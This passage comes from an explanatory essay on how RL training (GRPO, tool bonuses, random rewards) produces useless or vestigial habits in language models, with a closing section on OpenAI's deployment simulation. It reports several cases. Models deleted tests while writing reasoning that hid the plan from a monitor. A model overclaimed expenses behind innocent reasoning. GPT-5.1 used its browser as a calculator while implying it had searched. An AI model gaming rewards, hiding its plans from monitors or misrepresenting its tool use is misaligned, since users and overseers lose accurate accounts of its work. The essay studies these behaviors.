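The reason is that the added rewards telescope, meaning that nearly all the terms cancel when one adds them up. Over a task of T steps, with each reward discounted for its delay, the total is

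[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential at the end of the task is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the learner started, so it shifts every policy's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies therefore also remain nearly optimal. Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, write out the same proof for a program that chooses a language agent's next operation, such as retrieving a document or checking a draft.

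The added reward can still speed up learning because it arrives early. Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from the subgoals reached so far. For a search agent, the subgoals might be finding each of the facts needed for the answer. The potential would rise when a search found a new fact, but not when the agent repeated that search.

Standard GRPO can't use this early guidance, however, because it gives each rollout a single score. Adding potential-based rewards to that score, with no discount and a final potential of zero, changes the score of every rollout on a question by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's mean removes the change. Such rewards can help only if the training method assigns credit step by step. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any process reward that changes the advantages in standard GRPO.

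Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless more is known about the task, any added reward that is not potential-based could make a worse policy score best. In many tasks, such a reward may still do no harm.

### Why a tool bonus does not cancel

If a developer adds a fixed bonus b to the reward for every tool call, a rollout with n calls gets an extra b × n. The agent chooses n, so this total depends on its policy. A potential-based reward can match the bonus at each call if the potential Φ is b times the number of calls made so far, since with no discount each call then adds b. But the potential must return to zero at the end, so the final step would have to subtract b × n, and a tool bonus leaves out that subtraction.

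Developers often limit the bonus for tool calls. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for training search agents, gives it only for answers that earn some credit for correctness and stops increasing it after 30 calls. Other methods give it once per rollout, however many calls the rollout contains. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate but can still change which course of action scores best. An agent can earn a one-time tool bonus with a single useless call.

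Consider a bonus b paid once on a correct answer that includes a tool call, where a correct answer is itself worth 1. Calling the tool is the better choice whenever

P(correct with tool) × (1 + b) > P(correct without tool)

If the tool makes no difference, the two probabilities are equal and any positive bonus satisfies the inequality, provided the agent is sometimes right. With a bonus of 0.2, the agent earns more reward on average by calling the tool even if the call lowers accuracy from 90% to 76%, because 0.76 × 1.2 is about 0.91. Such harmful calls do seem to occur. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a bonus of 0.1 increased both helpful and harmful calls in an image-reading model. Yi and Song construct an extreme case in which checking an answer always ruins it, but checking still earns the most reward once its bonus exceeds the whole reward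 for success.

Under a standing tool bonus, a useless call is optimal rather than superstitious, because the scoring program rewards the call itself. Useless calls can also arise without an explicit bonus. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a reward much like the cyclist's, which credited a chemistry agent for making the required tool calls and did not penalize any others. The agent made 18.33 calls per question, while the reference solutions needed 3.15 on average, and in 97% of episodes it used up its calls without answering.

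### Four correct answers

The theorem concerns which policy is best, but training does not reach that policy immediately. To see how a bonus affects an agent during training, suppose the model answers a question correctly in all four of its rollouts, two with a tool call and two without. The call contributes nothing. The table shows the rewards and GRPO advantages, with the two tool-call rollouts listed first.

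| Payment for the tool call | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.2 | 1.2, 1.2, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Bonus of 0.02 | 1.02, 1.02, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Cost of 0.02 | 0.98, 0.98, 1, 1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

In the first row the mean is 1.1 and every reward is 0.1 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.1 and the advantages are +1 and −1. In the second row the distances and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, so the advantages are the same. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version, used in the earlier example with eight rollouts, gives ±0.87 in both rows.) A developer who cuts the bonus to a tenth to weaken its influence gets no reduction on questions like this one.

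According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the division keeps advantages comparable between questions whose rewards have different ranges. Its side effect on small rewards and penalties is general. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that if all the rollouts in a group are correct and differ only in their number of useless calls, the advantages do not depend on the penalty per call. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, found the same effect with a score for how a model's uncertainty varied during its reasoning. They limited the score's influence to 0.05 either way, while the gap between answers that agreed with the majority and answers that did not was 2. When all the answers in a group agreed, the weight they had given the score had almost no effect on the advantages.

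This makes a bonus more influential as the agent improves. Early in training, most groups contain wrong answers, and correctness accounts for most of the differences in reward. Later, more groups are entirely correct. Those groups would have no effect on the policy without a bonus, but with one, the only behavior they reinforce is calling the tool.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that the division can also magnify very small differences between rewards, including noise, to values of around one. If a grading model scores four equally good answers 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 for no particular reason, GRPO will strongly reinforce whatever the highest-scoring rollout happened to contain. Such noise is a more plausible source of real superstition than a tool bonus.

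### What happens when the bonus stops

In the third row of the table, the developer has removed the bonus. All four rewards are 1, so all four advantages are zero. (Strictly, the formula divides zero by zero, so training programs add a tiny constant to the denominator.) If the agent was calling the tool in half its rollouts on this question, it will keep doing so, because the update makes the call neither more nor less likely.

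Skinner's hopping pigeon eventually slowed down when its food stopped, but losing the bonus does not in itself weaken the agent's habit. When the bonus ends, the rewards for rollouts with a tool call fall to the level of the rest of their group, and training would discourage the call only if they fell below that level. Training is therefore neutral toward the habit, which can persist without any accidental reward to maintain it.

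A habit that persists in this way should depend on the agent's history. Two agents trained with the same final reward could end up with different habits if only one had once received a bonus. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* reports a result that fits this pattern. One model kept calling tools after its tool rewards ended, while a model trained on the same second-stage data and accuracy reward, but without the earlier tool rewards, made far fewer calls. The extra calls could have persisted because the accuracy reward neither encouraged nor discouraged them, though they may also have been useful.

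The last row of the table shows that even a very small penalty per call reverses the signs. Adding a penalty is an obvious remedy, but the division makes a small penalty as strong as a large one on such questions, and a badly designed one can also eliminate useful calls. *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific images, stopped using tools altogether when its initial reward gave full marks for tool use to rollouts with no calls.

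### Limits of the example

Real groups often contain wrong answers. Suppose four of eight rollouts are right and four are wrong, two of each include a useless call, and the call earns a bonus only when the answer is right. With a bonus of 0.2, the right rollouts get advantages of +1.17 with the call and +0.81 without it, and the wrong ones get −0.99. The advantages of the four rollouts with the call add up to +0.36. With a bonus of 0.02 they add up to only +0.04, so the size of the bonus matters a great deal in this example. Without a bonus they add up to zero, as before, but only because the call is equally common in right and wrong rollouts. If the call sometimes confuses the model or uses up its turns, it will be more common in the wrong ones, and training on correctness alone will reduce it.

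Peng and colleagues' results suggest that such pressure can be considerable. They took an image-reading model that had learned from worked examples to crop parts of a picture, then trained it further by rewarding only correct answers. They counted a call as spurious unless it gave the right answer a higher score than the model gave it both when answering immediately and when shown a random patch of the picture. On one set of test questions, the number of calls per question fell from 2.68 to 1.84, while the spurious share fell only from 88.2% to 82.1%. They conclude that the reward changed how often the model called the tool but not which calls it kept making.

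Multiplying the figures out, however, shows that spurious calls fell from about 2.36 to 1.51 per question, while the others stayed at about 0.32 or 0.33. Training therefore removed more than a third of the spurious calls and apparently none of the useful ones, though many spurious calls remained. Because Peng and colleagues had filtered the training questions by difficulty, relatively few groups may have been entirely correct. In that case, neutrality would have protected the habit less than it does on easy questions.

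Some variants of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation. The best known, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses the reward minus the group's mean as the advantage. In the example with four correct answers, this gives advantages of ±0.1 for the larger bonus and ±0.01 for the smaller one. Researchers dropped the division mainly because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. By the formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), an improvement on a question that the model gets right 95% of the time counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement at 50%. Peng and colleagues keep the division for correctness and leave it out for the penalty for calls. None of these changes affects the third row of the table, where equal rewards give zero advantages with or without the division, so the habit would persist.

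Many training programs also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before training. Gwak and Ritter, for example, apply this penalty separately from the advantages, so it can act even when every advantage is zero. If the reference model seldom called the tool, the penalty will gradually weaken the habit once the bonus is gone. But if the developer starts a new stage of training with the habituated model as the reference, the penalty will help preserve the habit.

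Finally, training on other questions changes the same parameters, so an agent that learns to search more on factual questions may also search more on arithmetic. This happened in the experiment by Yang and colleagues with uninformative tags, although tags linked to the Python tool, which their agent had not learned to use well, had little effect. Training on other tasks could also make a useless call less likely, for example by teaching the agent to answer briefly. A habit that training neither rewards nor penalizes directly can therefore become stronger or weaker, and an outcome reward does not correct it on questions that the agent always answers correctly.

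## Habits that no reward asked for: unrun code and unused reasoning

Habits that grew during training although no reward depended on them are better candidates for superstition than tool calls made to earn a bonus. Researchers have examined two such habits closely, and neither involves a working tool. In one, a math model trained with random rewards wrote more and more Python code that was never run. In the other, a model that judged loan applications kept writing paragraphs of analysis that it may no longer have needed.

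### Rewards at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba. Between runs, they changed only the rule for giving a rollout a reward of 1 or 0. They measured progress on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where the model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Rollouts that earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
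|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching its most common answer, on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Those picked at random, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Other reward probabilities also worked, even 0.001, at which nearly every group of rollouts would have received only zeros. At a probability of exactly zero, the model did not change, as expected when all rewards are equal.

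A fairly good model gives mostly right answers, so random rewards land mostly on right answers. Shao and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, and most of the rollouts it then penalizes are right too.

Before the training, 65.0% of the model's responses to MATH-500 contained Python, although it had no interpreter. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), for example, the model wrote a short program, made up its output, 10.816653826391969, and then gave the correct answer, 3√13. The made-up output is right to 14 decimal places. During training with random rewards, the share of responses containing Python gradually rose to 95.6%.

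The code was probably useful, even though writing it resembles a useless tool call and the model had no tool to run it. The original model got 60.9% of problems right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. That difference could arise if the model wrote code mainly for easier problems, so Shao and colleagues also made it begin every response with a sentence saying it would use Python. Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any further training. Writing a program may help by making the model set out the calculation in order. When the model was trained with the different rewards, an average of 58.3% of its gain came from problems on which it switched from plain language to code.

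The same habit hurt other models. The opening sentence about Python cut the score of one of Meta's small Llama models from 36.8% to 8.2%. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, already wrote code in 92.2% of its responses and did worse with it than without it. When the reward improved this model, nearly all of the gain came from problems on which it stopped using code. With correct rewards, unlike with random ones, the mathematics model's use of code first rose sharply and then declined as it got better at reasoning in plain language.

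Random rewards did little for the Llama models and for OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. Most of these models never wrote code for the problems. Shao and colleagues concluded that the training brought out something that Qwen2.5-Math had learned earlier and the other models had not.

### How clipping could favor a common habit

If random rewards push equally hard toward and away from code, they can't explain on their own why code became more common. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause was clipping, a limit in GRPO that keeps the policy from changing too much at once.

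The limit matters because the training program often makes several updates with the same batch of rollouts. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. For each token, the program therefore computes a ratio:

r = probability under the current policy / probability when the token was written

A common setting allows r to range from 0.8 to 1.2. If a rollout has a positive advantage, training raises the probabilities of its tokens, but stops raising a token's probability once r passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, training lowers the probabilities, but stops lowering a token's probability once r falls below 0.8. Training can still lower r when it is above 1.2 and raise it when it is below 0.8.

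With random rewards, updates to a token's probability inside the range are as likely to raise it as lower it, so they average out to zero. Outside the range, only updates back toward the range remain. A token with a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, after which training can only lower its probability. But a token with a probability of 85% (an example from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning or Memorization?*) has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach. Over many updates, the policy could drift toward whatever it already did most often, which in Qwen2.5-Math included writing Python.

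To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. In one, they switched it off in the program, and in the other two, they made only one update per batch, so that r always stayed at 1. With clipping, code use and accuracy both increased. Without it, neither increased reliably in 650 steps, though individual runs got better or worse by chance. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they give clipping as the explanation and add that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

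### Test questions the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the answers, so they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text and let it continue. It reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after Qwen2.5 came out, the Qwen model completed none of the texts and answered 2.0% correctly. Its training data almost certainly included much of MATH-500.

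It is less clear whether this explains the gains. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained the model on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. They concluded that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 only by helping the model retrieve memorized answers.

However, the new problems also differ from the old ones in their answers, which are often long decimals. The model so rarely got one exactly right that Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses. Random rewards might have failed on these problems because they were hard or because writing code did not help. Memorization does not rule out a role for code either. Some of the solutions the model produced from incomplete questions contained valid Python that was never run, so it may have learned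 those answers together with the code. Recall alone also does not easily explain Shao and colleagues' finding that the model stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed.

Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat format, which marks where a user's message ends and the reply begins, substantially lowered the original model's score. Much of the improvement during training brought the model back to about the score it had reached without the format. Some of the 21.4-point gain may therefore be recovery from an unfamiliar prompt format.

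### A second look at clipping

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, December 2025) reported several new runs of the same model with random rewards and settings taken from the original experiment. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, nearly the reverse of the original results. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens at a time.

They support this with a calculation that the correction due to clipping was at most about one seventeenth the size of the ordinary update. The calculation is limited evidence by itself, because ordinary updates under random rewards point in random directions and largely cancel, while a bias accumulates. A steady bias one seventeenth the size of the random updates would exceed their combined effect after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. The runs in which accuracy rose without clipping are better evidence, although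 Shao and colleagues had also seen this happen occasionally and attributed it to chance.

Chen and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over different outputs, consistently fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so concentrating the policy was not what raised the scores. It may still explain why code became more common, because if a policy increasingly favors its most common outputs, a habit found in 65% of responses could well grow to 95%. The effect would depend on the clipping settings, since *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the lower and upper limits have opposite effects on entropy.

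In place of clipping, Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose c of the G rollouts in a group are right. If one subtracts the group's mean from each reward and adds up the results for the right rollouts, correct rewards give a total of

c(G − c) / G

Random rewards give an average total of zero, so the formula also measures what they lose. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight rollouts are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. This helps explain why training is smoother for strong models. It doesn't explain why they improve, because the average push toward right answers is zero however strong the model is. The loss is also 1.75 when only two rollouts are right, so by this measure random rewards are as safe for a very weak model as for a strong one.

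Their experiments with other models are more informative. A Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen mathematics model did not improve similarly, though it had probably been trained on the test questions too. Prior training on the questions is evidently not enough to produce the effect, but it could still be necessary, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

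### Gains on newly made problems

The best evidence that random rewards can help without memorized answers comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They generated new arithmetic word problems and trained copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its original training. One copy, saved soon after the developers switched to a more specialized mixture of text, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points across eight runs with random rewards.

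Results differed widely between runs. Four of the eight reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for the average gain. The timing of the copy mattered just as much. Among 12 copies from this later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10. It is therefore unsurprising that Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in the one finished OLMo 2 model they tested or in its fine-tuned version.

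Mao and colleagues also gave an earlier and a later copy of the model the same rollouts with the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When they came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. The number of right answers that happened to be rewarded was the same for both copies, so it cannot explain why their gains differed. What a model has already learned must therefore affect how much it gains from random rewards.

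In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens, leaving nothing to solve. When the input still included the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the entire input was random, no run exceeded 23%. The training in the successful runs can only have strengthened some general way of responding to such instructions. Mao and colleagues allow that the change may be shallow, with the model becoming more reliable at giving answers it could already produce.

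*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, calls the cause of these gains an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Wu and colleagues reproduced part of the original finding, the rise in Qwen2.5-Math's score under random rewards. The reported rise in unrun code may also be real, since none of the rival explanations contradicts it. However, the effect is not unique to Qwen, and it is doubtful that clipping caused the higher scores. Nobody has shown that random rewards taught a model mathematics it did not know.

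### Comparison with food on a timer

A random reward does not depend on what the model does, just as the food did not depend on what Skinner's pigeons did. The unrun code could therefore be a superstition, judging by the first of the three questions, which is whether the reward depended on the act.

The habit of writing unrun code grew differently from the pigeons' habits, because GRPO has no counterpart to Skinner's feedback loop. As code spreads through a group of rollouts, it becomes equally more common in those with positive and negative advantages, so only chance or a bias in the training procedure, such as clipping, can make it grow. Skinner's pigeons received nothing equivalent to a negative advantage, although unrewarded repetitions did weaken an act.

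The habit also differs in origin from those of Skinner's birds, because the code was already common before the rewards began. In that respect the model was more like Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons. The runs without clipping may be the closest match to Skinner's birds, since the same model improved or deteriorated by chance, and superstitions should likewise vary from learner to learner. The increase in code under clipping looks more like a shared tendency that the procedure amplified.

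Finally, the code seems to have helped the model answer, whereas turning in circles did nothing to bring the pigeons food. A behavior can be useful for a task even when the reward is unrelated to it, but an observer who knew only that the code was never run would have thought it was useless.

Random rewards can also serve as a control. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including them when testing a new training method, to see how much a model improves without any useful signal. The same control would work for tool calls. If an agent's calls increased as much under random rewards as under correct ones, the increase would not be evidence that the calls were helping.

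### Reasoning that accompanies success

Developers do not normally give rewards at random, but useless text can also become more common under an ordinary outcome reward, because it tends to appear alongside right answers. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) argues that much of the reasoning models write before answering is of this kind. He calls it vestigial, after organs that have lost their function through evolution.

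In the main example from *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to read short descriptions of imaginary loan applicants, write an analysis, and recommend approval or rejection. They did not tell the model that the correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. It learned this rule within about 150 training steps and then followed it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants.

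The model's written analyses never gave nationality as a reason for its decisions. They mentioned it in 43.9% of cases, hardly more than the 42.8% before training, and usually only while summarizing the application. The model gave other reasons instead. When two 65-year-old men differed only in nationality and each spent $1,090 a year more than he earned, it treated the shortfall as a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of high risk for the American.

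Biddulph's explanation follows from the way GRPO assigns credit. Suppose the model writes eight analyses of the Canadian's application, four ending in approval and four in rejection. The approvals get an advantage of +1 and the rejections −1. If the model calls the shortfall minor in three of the approvals and one of the rejections, the advantages for that phrase add up to 3 − 1 = +2. The phrase becomes more common in analyses of Canadian applicants whether or not it influenced the decisions.

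Meanwhile, the model may learn to go straight from the word "Canadian" to approval in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Once it approves every Canadian, all the rewards in such a group are the same, so the phrases persist for the same reason that a tool habit does after its bonus ends. In Biddulph's view, written reasoning and direct computation are competing ways to obtain the reward, and the model keeps whatever mixture of the two it is using when it begins to obtain the reward consistently.

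Some evidence suggests that training strengthens habits that already accompany right answers. Arditi and colleagues repeated the training with other hidden rules, based on characteristics such as gender, education or income. The model tended to cite the relevant characteristic more often after training if citing it had previously gone along with right answers, and less often if it had gone along with wrong ones. The changes were mostly small, and the researchers call these results preliminary because it was hard to judge when an analysis really relied on a characteristic.

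The experiment is less suited to showing that reasoning persists when nothing in training maintains it. Arditi and colleagues gave up to 2 points for the right recommendation and up to 0.5 for putting the reasoning and the recommendation between the requested tags. The model would presumably have lost part of that 0.5 if it had left out the analysis, so the reward encouraged it to write one, although it did not determine its content. The training also penalized departures from the original model, which wrote analyses too.

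### Making the model answer at once

Biddulph predicted that the trained model would not need its analysis, and Arditi tested this by forcing it to begin with the recommendation. Agreement with the hidden rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%. Agreement was 81.3% when rewritten instructions asked only for a recommendation.

Biddulph took this as confirmation that the reasoning was vestigial, and attributed the drop to the unfamiliar situation. The higher score with the rewritten instructions fits that explanation. But about half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Without its analysis, the model kept roughly half its advantage over guessing under the original instructions and a little under two thirds under the new ones. These figures show that the model had partly learned to apply the rule directly, though the analysis may still have contributed.

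An earlier test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the model did use what it wrote. They took 1,200 analyses that did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the original description, and had the model make a new recommendation from the old analysis. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. When the nationality and the analysis favored opposite recommendations, the model usually followed the analysis.

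One commenter on that experiment suggested how to reconcile the two results. The model may decide based on the nationality before it writes anything, then write an analysis to match. When it reaches the recommendation, reading the decision off a long, one-sided analysis is easier than finding a single word in the application. Nothing in training discourages the model from relying on the analysis, because there it always matched the decision. Arditi agreed. He also tried the commenter's suggestion of letting the model add to the old analysis before deciding, and the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%, so the model could sometimes correct the misleading analysis.

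For tool calls, this means that altering a result and removing the call can lead to different conclusions about whether the call mattered. An agent might follow a false search result even though it would have answered correctly without searching. Such a call would be unnecessary but not decorative, since its result affected the answer.

### Objections to the vestigial account

Biddulph gave two other main examples. In one, Anthropic's researchers put the answers to a multiple-choice test into a model's input, and the model used them while writing invented justifications. In the other, an OpenAI model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When trained only on the outcome, the model briefly stated its plan and deleted the tests. When trained with a monitor that penalized any mention of the plan, it wrote at length as if trying to solve the real problem, but still deleted the tests.

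A commenter doubted that these examples would generalize. The Anthropic case might involve inputs unlike those in training, and the OpenAI case involved training against a monitor, so the reward depended on more than outcomes. The commenter expected most of the surplus reasoning to disappear if developers rewarded only outcomes, penalized length and tested on inputs like those in training.

Biddulph replied that, as far as he knew, the Anthropic model had been trained and tested in the same setting. The loan model answers the first two doubts better, because its test applicants came from the same generator as its training applicants and no monitor was involved. However, it had no length penalty, and Biddulph largely agreed with his critic on that point. He thought a penalty would probably remove vestigial reasoning, though it might also teach models to pack hidden information into fewer words.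 He also saw some value in the surplus reasoning, since it preserves a record of what the model once tended to think about.

Zeng and colleagues added a small penalty per call to their mathematics agent's training, which cut its calls by more than half. This supports the idea that even a small penalty can remove much of a surplus habit. It does not directly test the vestigial account, because the penalty would also reduce calls that still help a little if it exceeded the reward they added.

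Another commenter asked why the long, pointless attempts survived only in the model trained with a monitor, when a vague phrase followed by deletion would have earned the same reward with less writing. Biddulph suggested that models tend to begin with some obvious form of planning, and that the monitor ruled out plans to delete the tests, which left plans to solve the problem. He conceded that the two training runs might also have differed by chance. His account of the OpenAI model is speculation, as he says, and checking it would require following that model's reasoning through training.

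In a further experiment, a commenter trained a model to file expense claims. The model earned more reward for larger claims and lost reward if it openly planned to lie. It learned to overclaim while writing innocent reasoning, and kept overclaiming when the commenter scrambled or deleted that reasoning. The result is cleaner than the loan officer's, but the commenter gave no figures. The experiment also involved a monitor, so it doesn't answer the first objection. The commenter had not managed to create a case where the model needed to plan its deception and still got it past the monitor.

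That failure points to a limit on the whole account, because a model can approve Canadians or inflate a number in one forward pass but can't work out a 20-line proof in one. Biddulph thought surplus reasoning could appear even in long proofs, if a model learned to take five steps at once but kept writing out all 20. Tool calls have a similar limit. A model can't learn to do without a search if the answer changes from day to day, but it can learn a fixed fact or a type of calculation and keep calling the tool for it. If the vestigial account applies to agents, their leftover calls should be concentrated on questions where their accuracy without tools rose during training.

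## GPT-5.1 and the browser used as a calculator

The unrun code and the loan analyses came from models trained for research, but a similar oddity appeared in a commercial product, ChatGPT, in November 2025, when OpenAI released its reasoning model GPT-5.1 Thinking. The model sometimes used its web-browsing tool as a calculator and behaved as though it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this calculator hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It was the only significant new kind of misbehavior they knew of in ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the releases the company studied.

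### Wasted calls and misleading calls

The comment-only Python block in the *CodeDance* log wasted a little computing time, and any reader could see that it did nothing. A browser call that only does arithmetic is more useful in one way, because its result may be correct and end up in the answer, but it misleads the user about where the answer came from.

Suppose a user asks for a city's current population density. The model recalls a population figure from training, uses the browser to divide it by the city's area, and replies as though it had looked everything up. The division is right, but the population figure may be years old. A user who thinks the model searched for the figure has less reason to check it, so the misleading reply does the most harm when the figure is wrong.

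OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests of GPT-5.2, defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Calculator hacking fits this definition whether or not the model has anything like an intention to mislead.

Such calls can also mislead developers who count browser calls to estimate how many answers rest on research.

### What the reward may have been

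OpenAI's researchers classify calculator hacking as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developers wanted. If they are right, the reward depended on the behavior, so the behavior was not superstition in Skinner's sense. However, Williams and colleagues do not describe the reward, and several kinds of reward could have produced the behavior.

A bonus for browser calls would be enough to produce this behavior, because doing a sum is a quick way to make a call. A grading model that preferred answers that looked well researched could also have encouraged it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests another possible cause, that the model had to cite sources after a real search but not after a calculation.

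These explanations predict different patterns. If the model was collecting a bonus, it should often have made the calls on questions that needed no search. If it was avoiding citations, it should have made them mostly on questions where a search would have been appropriate.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers usually test a new model on prompts they have written or chosen to be difficult. These tests reveal little about how often a behavior will occur in ordinary use, and they can easily miss a behavior nobody thought to test for. Deployment simulation, the method Williams and colleagues studied, starts from real conversations instead.

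The researchers sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed identifying information. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the researchers' list. For each kind on the updated list, the researchers finalize the instructions for a grading model and use the share of replies it flags as their forecast. After the release, they apply the same grader to real replies and compare the result with the forecast.

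The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, and for misaligned behavior it also read the new model's private reasoning. The simulation covered only one reply per conversation, because simulating several did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for ChatGPT as a whole.

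When the researchers had GPT-5.1 write new replies in old GPT-5 conversations, the audit found calculator hacking. OpenAI could therefore have learned of the behavior before the release, even if the old conversations contained no examples of it. But the researchers ran this test when they already knew about the behavior. They consider it limited evidence that the audit is sensitive, because it covers a single, fairly common behavior. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

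### A forecast 21 times too low

GPT-5.4 was a stricter test. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 behaviors before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The table gives five of the results per 100,000 assistant turns (single replies).

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
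|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was the worst of the 20. It implied a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's real rate, but the rate more than tripled. The forecast was off by a factor of 21, compared with 3.2 for an assumption of no change. Most forecasts were much closer, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases OpenAI studied. The simulation predicted the large increase in lying about tools almost exactly.

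Chance is unlikely to explain the miss. The researchers sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, so its rate corresponds to roughly 250 flagged replies. The rate for GPT-5.2 is based on only about 22 flagged replies, but even with so few, a threefold difference is hard to attribute to sampling.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations that users had started with GPT-5.4 itself. This divides the error into two parts:

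forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on GPT-5.2 conversations / simulated rate on GPT-5.4 conversations) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4 conversations / real rate)

The first part measures the effect of using older conversations. The second measures the effect of the simulated environment, because both sides use the same model and the same kind of conversation. Using older conversations changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking, the simulated environment must account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8.

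The researchers are less certain about what differed in the environment. They suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. Tools add another difficulty because their results depend on things outside the conversation. For example, a web search repeated weeks later may return different pages.

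A separate experiment suggests that researchers can overcome this difficulty, at least for coding. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools of coding agents inside OpenAI. They gave the model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge shown one real and one simulated run picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the model lacked these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

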